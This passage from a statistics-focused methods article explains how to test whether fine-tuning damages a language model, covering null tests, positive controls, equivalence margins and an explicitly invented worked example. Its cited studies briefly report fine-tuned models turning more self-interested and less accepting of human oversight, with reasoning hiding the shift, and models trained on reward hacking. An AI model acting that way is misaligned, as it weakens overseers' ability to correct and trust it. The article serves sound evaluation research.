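Repeating the fine-tuning shows whether the recipe or one unlucky run caused the damage. Both accuracy and behaviour vary between runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and the model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a case where a new seed cut the share of true statements that a model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%. They attribute the drop to a shift in the model's preferred answer rather than to lost reasoning ability, because its results on false and undecidable statements did not change.

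If the score is at the floor, the researcher briefly retrains the model on other items and compares it with a control that never had the ability. The retraining may not need to include the lost subject. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes models that regained their mathematical ability after training on answer format alone.

### Null tests and positive controls

Kaplan's September 2026 study of language models checked its measurements by repeating them and by testing against a known value. It used 220 prompts in five areas, and a judge model rated every response from 1 to 7. It compared each modified model's rating with the average rating of two responses from the unmodified model.

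Comparing those two responses is a null test, because the model has not changed and the true difference is zero. The judge rated them 0.05 points apart on average, with an interval from −0.18 to +0.08. Individual results varied much more, with the unmodified model solving 19 of the 27 hard mathematics problems the first time and 15 the second.

A further null test checked the software using speculative decoding, in which a faster model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them by a rule that leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Any measured loss of quality must therefore come from the judge, chance or a fault in the code. During development, the test exposed two faults that Kaplan would otherwise have mistaken for real effects.

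A fine-tuning study can build a similar test with LoRA. If the matrix B is all zeros, the correction BA is zero and the model is mathematically identical to the base model. Running this empty adapter through the evaluation would reveal a wrong chat template or a fault in how the software loads adapters.

Positive controls check that the evaluation detects real damage. Kaplan used two versions of early exit that had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier tests, and he recorded these figures as predictions. The new test detected both losses but measured them at 1.07 and 1.67 points, 1.8 and 1.6 times the predicted sizes. He attributes the gap to more random sampling and the addition of hard multi-step problems. The controls show that the test can detect and rank damage, but the size of a loss measured on one set of prompts may not carry over to another.

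Two useful positive controls for this design are a copy of the base model trained to write its answers in an unreadable form and a copy damaged by training at a very high learning rate. If the evaluation doesn't classify the first as a format failure and the second as a collapse, its classification of an unknown model is weak evidence.

### How to show that little has changed

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out differences at least as large as a margin fixed in advance. Kaplan chose a margin of 0.3 rating points, which he considered the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

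For a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, the average change was +0.01 points. The standard deviation across the 220 prompts was 0.84, so the standard error is 0.84/√220, or 0.057. To rule out a loss of 0.3 points or more, the average change must be at least 1.645 standard errors above −0.3. To rule out a gain of that size, it must be at least 1.645 standard errors below +0.3. It is more than five standard errors from each limit, which rules out both.

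The same test can use a 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% on each side. The interval is 0.01 ± 1.645 × 0.057, or −0.08 to +0.10. It lies entirely inside ±0.3, so the compressed model passes. The table adds three results from the study, with 90% intervals calculated from its published figures.

| Comparison | Change in rating | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Equivalent within ±0.3? |
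|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4-bit, all prompts | +0.01 | −0.08 to +0.10 | Not shown | Yes |
| Qwen, 4-bit, hard problems only | +0.24 | −0.06 to +0.53 | Not shown | Undecided |
| Llama, speculative decoding | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen, 3-bit, all prompts | −0.70 | −0.83 to −0.57 | Yes | No |

A difference can thus be statistically significant and still too small to matter. (The Llama result should have been zero, and Kaplan could not explain it.) *NOLLI* found the same pattern when it compared English and Korean puzzles using an equivalence margin of ten points. Four of 12 models did significantly better in one language, but by at most 4.8 points, and all 12 passed the equivalence test.

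For right-or-wrong items, the number of prompts needed depends on how many items change in either direction. Singh gives a formula for 80% power when the true difference is zero:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

Here d is the share of items on which the two models differ and m is the margin. If d is 14%, a typical figure for compressed models on MMLU, a margin of ten points requires about 87 items, five points about 350, and two points about 2,160. Fine-tuning may change more items than compression does, which would increase these numbers, and any true difference in accuracy between the models increases them further.

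Twenty prompts can't establish equivalence within ten points, even if every result stays the same. The model could still have lost the ability on up to 13.9% of such prompts, by the exact form of the rule of three. Bringing that limit below 10% would take 29 prompts with no changes.

Few developers who claim equivalence run such a test. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as the original and found no numerical margin stated in advance for any of them. Equal scores are also poor evidence that nothing changed. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons between an original and a compressed model, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different items right.

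### When reasoning hides a change

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) applied the method to fine-tuned models in October. The study measures dispositions, such as whether a model turns down power it doesn't need, but its design is also well suited to measuring capabilities.

Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. Every model received the same amount of training, so comparing them with the one trained only on correct answers isolated the effect of the harmful content. A capability study could use the same method to find out whether the training data or the training itself caused the damage. Two of Kaplan's tests, on self-interest and on accepting human oversight, used 30 questions each, with six paraphrases of every question. He treated the 30 questions,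 not the 180 prompts, as the independent units.

The table shows the change in how often the model gave the aligned answer on self-interest, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the change looks like a threshold between 75% and 90%, but the same models change steadily with reasoning off. At 75%, the test with reasoning could have detected a shift of about 3 points, so low precision can't explain why it missed a shift of 30. These results don't show whether reasoning hides lost capabilities in the same way, but researchers can easily run the test with both settings. At the very least, they need to use the same setting for the base and fine-tuned models.

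The null tests compared two runs of the same model across 40 combinations of model and settings. The 95% intervals indicated a difference in two cases, the number expected by chance. The equivalence bounds are weaker evidence, because Kaplan calculated them after the experiments without having fixed a margin in advance. They describe how large a change would still be consistent with the data.

Kaplan also counted how often each model ran out of tokens before answering. The unmodified model almost never did, but the model trained on correct advice ran out at least once on 30% of the prompts, and the one trained on harmful advice on 40%. In the main experiments, he asked again when this happened. A later experiment cut the reasoning short instead and found a shift of about 4 points at the 75% level, so asking again may have hidden part of the change.

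### Why claims about behaviour need a capability check

A fine-tuned model can behave strangely because it learned new tendencies or because it no longer works properly. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuned models used in misalignment research. They asked each model 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and a judge model sorted the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold at once. When asked who it was, GPT-4.1 took the same position every time, but a version fine-tuned on insecure code gave five incompatible identities.

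They also ran all the models on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning | 94% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 78% |
| Fine-tuned on reward hacking (exploiting the scoring rule) | 74% |
| Reward hacking, with reasoning in the training data | 85% |
| The other ten fine-tuned versions | 93–95% |

The three models that lost accuracy were among the most incoherent, and Graham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate incoherence from lost capability in these models. A researcher who measured only the models' contradictions might conclude that they had acquired several conflicting personas, even though general damage could be part of the cause.

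General damage doesn't explain all of the incoherence. Some versions contradicted themselves more than the original model without losing any accuracy on GSM8K. Adding reasoning to the insecure-code data kept the GSM8K score at 93%, but the model was still clearly less consistent than ordinary models. The GSM8K figures give accuracy but not availability, so some of the 16 and 20 lost points could come from answers in the wrong form.

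The reverse mistake is to rely on a capability score when behaviour has changed. To avoid this, *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) separately measures what a model can do, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. After training on legal data, one 80-billion-parameter model's MMLU-Pro score rose by 0.4%, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

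### Four cases with 90 prompts

For example, a company might train a model on its product catalogue, fine-tune it on customer-service conversations, and then want to know whether the model retains the catalogue information. The test has 30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard questions about different products. The control for the recovery test is a copy of the original model that was never trained on the catalogue.

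The numbers in the next table are invented and show one typical result for each case. "Collapse" here means that the model itself has broken down. A format failure or lost access can also bring the score to the floor in every tier, so the score alone can't distinguish either one from a collapse.

| Measure | Before | Gradual decline | Collapse | Format failure | Lost access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
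| Easy items right, of 30 | 30 | 29 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Medium items right, of 30 | 24 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard items right, of 30 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usable answers, of 90 | 90 | 89 | 9 | 4 | 88 |
| Right on a lenient reading, of 90 | 66 | 51 | 1 | 64 | 2 |
| Log-probability per token of the right answer | −0.15 | −0.32 | −5.1 | −0.20 | −2.4 |
| Total right after 100, 200, 300 and 400 updates | – | 63, 59, 55, 51 | 66, 64, 3, 1 | 65, 12, 0, 0 | 61, 9, 3, 2 |
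| Training runs that end at the floor | – | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Right after retraining, model and control | – | not needed | 5 and 4 | not needed | 58 and 4 |

In the gradual decline, the model lost 20 items and gained 5. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.004, and the 95% interval for the loss runs from 6 to 27 points. Neither the medium tier (9 lost, 2 gained, p = 0.07) nor the hard tier (10 lost, 3 gained, p = 0.09) shows a significant change on its own. Ninety prompts are enough to establish a decline of this size, but not to determine which tier declined more.

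Different measures separate different pairs of cases. The percentages below are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Question | Measure that answers it | Result in the example | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model declined or reached the floor? | Easy items | Decline: 83–99% right. The other three cases: at most 21% | The exact size of the decline |
| Did the model break down, or does it answer in the wrong form? | Lenient reading | Collapse: 0–6% right. Format failure: 61–79% | Whether the lenient reader makes mistakes |
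| Does the model still give readable answers? | Availability | Collapse: 5–18% usable. Lost access: 92–99% | Whether the knowledge is still stored |
| Is the knowledge still stored? | Recovery test with a control | Lost access: 58 right against 4, p below 0.001 | If recovery fails, whether stronger retraining would work |
| Was the fall sudden? | Checkpoints | Collapse: from 64 right to 3 within 100 updates | The path between checkpoints, and whether small steps are real |
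| Does the recipe usually cause it? | Several training runs | Collapse in 1 of 3 runs: a rate of 6–79% | Almost everything about the rate |

The log-probability of the right answer supports these conclusions but doesn't prove any of them. It is close to normal in the format failure, as expected if the model still knows the answers. It is low in the lost-access case, although most of the knowledge is still there. It would also be low if the knowledge had been erased, because in both cases the usual prompt no longer makes the right answer likely.

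The recovery test is the only measure here that distinguishes lost access from erased knowledge. In the collapse case, the retrained model did no better than the control, so it is unclear whether the model kept any of its knowledge.

### What it costs, and what to drop first

The evaluation needs only 1,530 responses, slightly more than one pass through GSM8K's test questions. Running the base model twice takes 180, testing four checkpoints from each of three training runs takes 1,080, and testing an empty adapter and two positive controls takes 270. A recovery test adds 180. Choosing the easy items may take as many responses as the evaluation itself, since each candidate needs about ten attempts.

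Writing 90 good items and training three models take much more work and compute. Extra training runs are worthwhile when the conclusion is about a training method, but they matter less when a developer only wants to know whether one model is fit for release.

An evaluation limited to 20 prompts should drop the hard tier first. Hard items have little room to show a loss, and they give almost no evidence about whether a model at the floor still works. Ten easy and ten medium items are a reasonable split. If a model that solved all ten easy items now solves none, the exact McNemar p-value is 0.002. The Wilson interval is 0–28% for none of ten and 72–100% for all ten, so ten easy items can still distinguish a working model from a collapsed one.

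The equivalence test also has to be dropped, and the size of a gradual decline will be very uncertain. A researcher who mainly wants to detect early losses, and doesn't expect a collapse, might reasonably use more medium items and fewer easy ones.

The design should keep availability, the lenient reading and a second run of the base model, since they need no new prompts. It should also keep a read through all 20 replies, any checkpoints already saved during training, and the log-probabilities if the researcher has access to them.

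### Are thresholds for collapse arbitrary?

Any fixed boundary between decline and collapse will separate some models that are nearly the same. *CapTrack* calls a relative loss of more than 20% "catastrophic" and one of 10% to 20% "major". Version A's fall from 15 right answers to 12 is a loss of exactly 20%. One more wrong answer would make the loss "catastrophic", although a difference of one item on 20 prompts is well within chance. Thede and colleagues use these labels only for readability and base their analysis on the continuous values.

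The meaning of a relative threshold also depends on the starting score. A fall from 75% to 60% and one from 10% to 8% are both relative losses of 20%, but the first is a net loss of 15 correct answers per 100 prompts and the second a net loss of 2. The problem is worse on multiple-choice tests, because part of the starting score comes from guessing.

This design depends less on a threshold because it uses the pattern of losses as well as their size. In the worked example, the declining model solved 29 of the 30 easy items and the collapsed model solved 1. Any cut-off between 2 and 29 would separate them, so the exact choice matters only for models that score between these two.

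Suppose a model solves 16 of the 30 easy items, 5 of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. It is too damaged for an ordinary decline, since a working model never misses the easy items, but it is also well above the floor. The report should give the three counts with their intervals, without calling the result a decline or a collapse. If the researcher needs a yes-or-no rule, for example to stop training automatically, the cut-off should depend on the model's intended use. A developer might accept two failures on easy questions in a writing assistant but none in a system that calculates drug doses. Fixing the rule before seeing the scores prevents the researcher from choosing a cut-off that gives the preferred answer.
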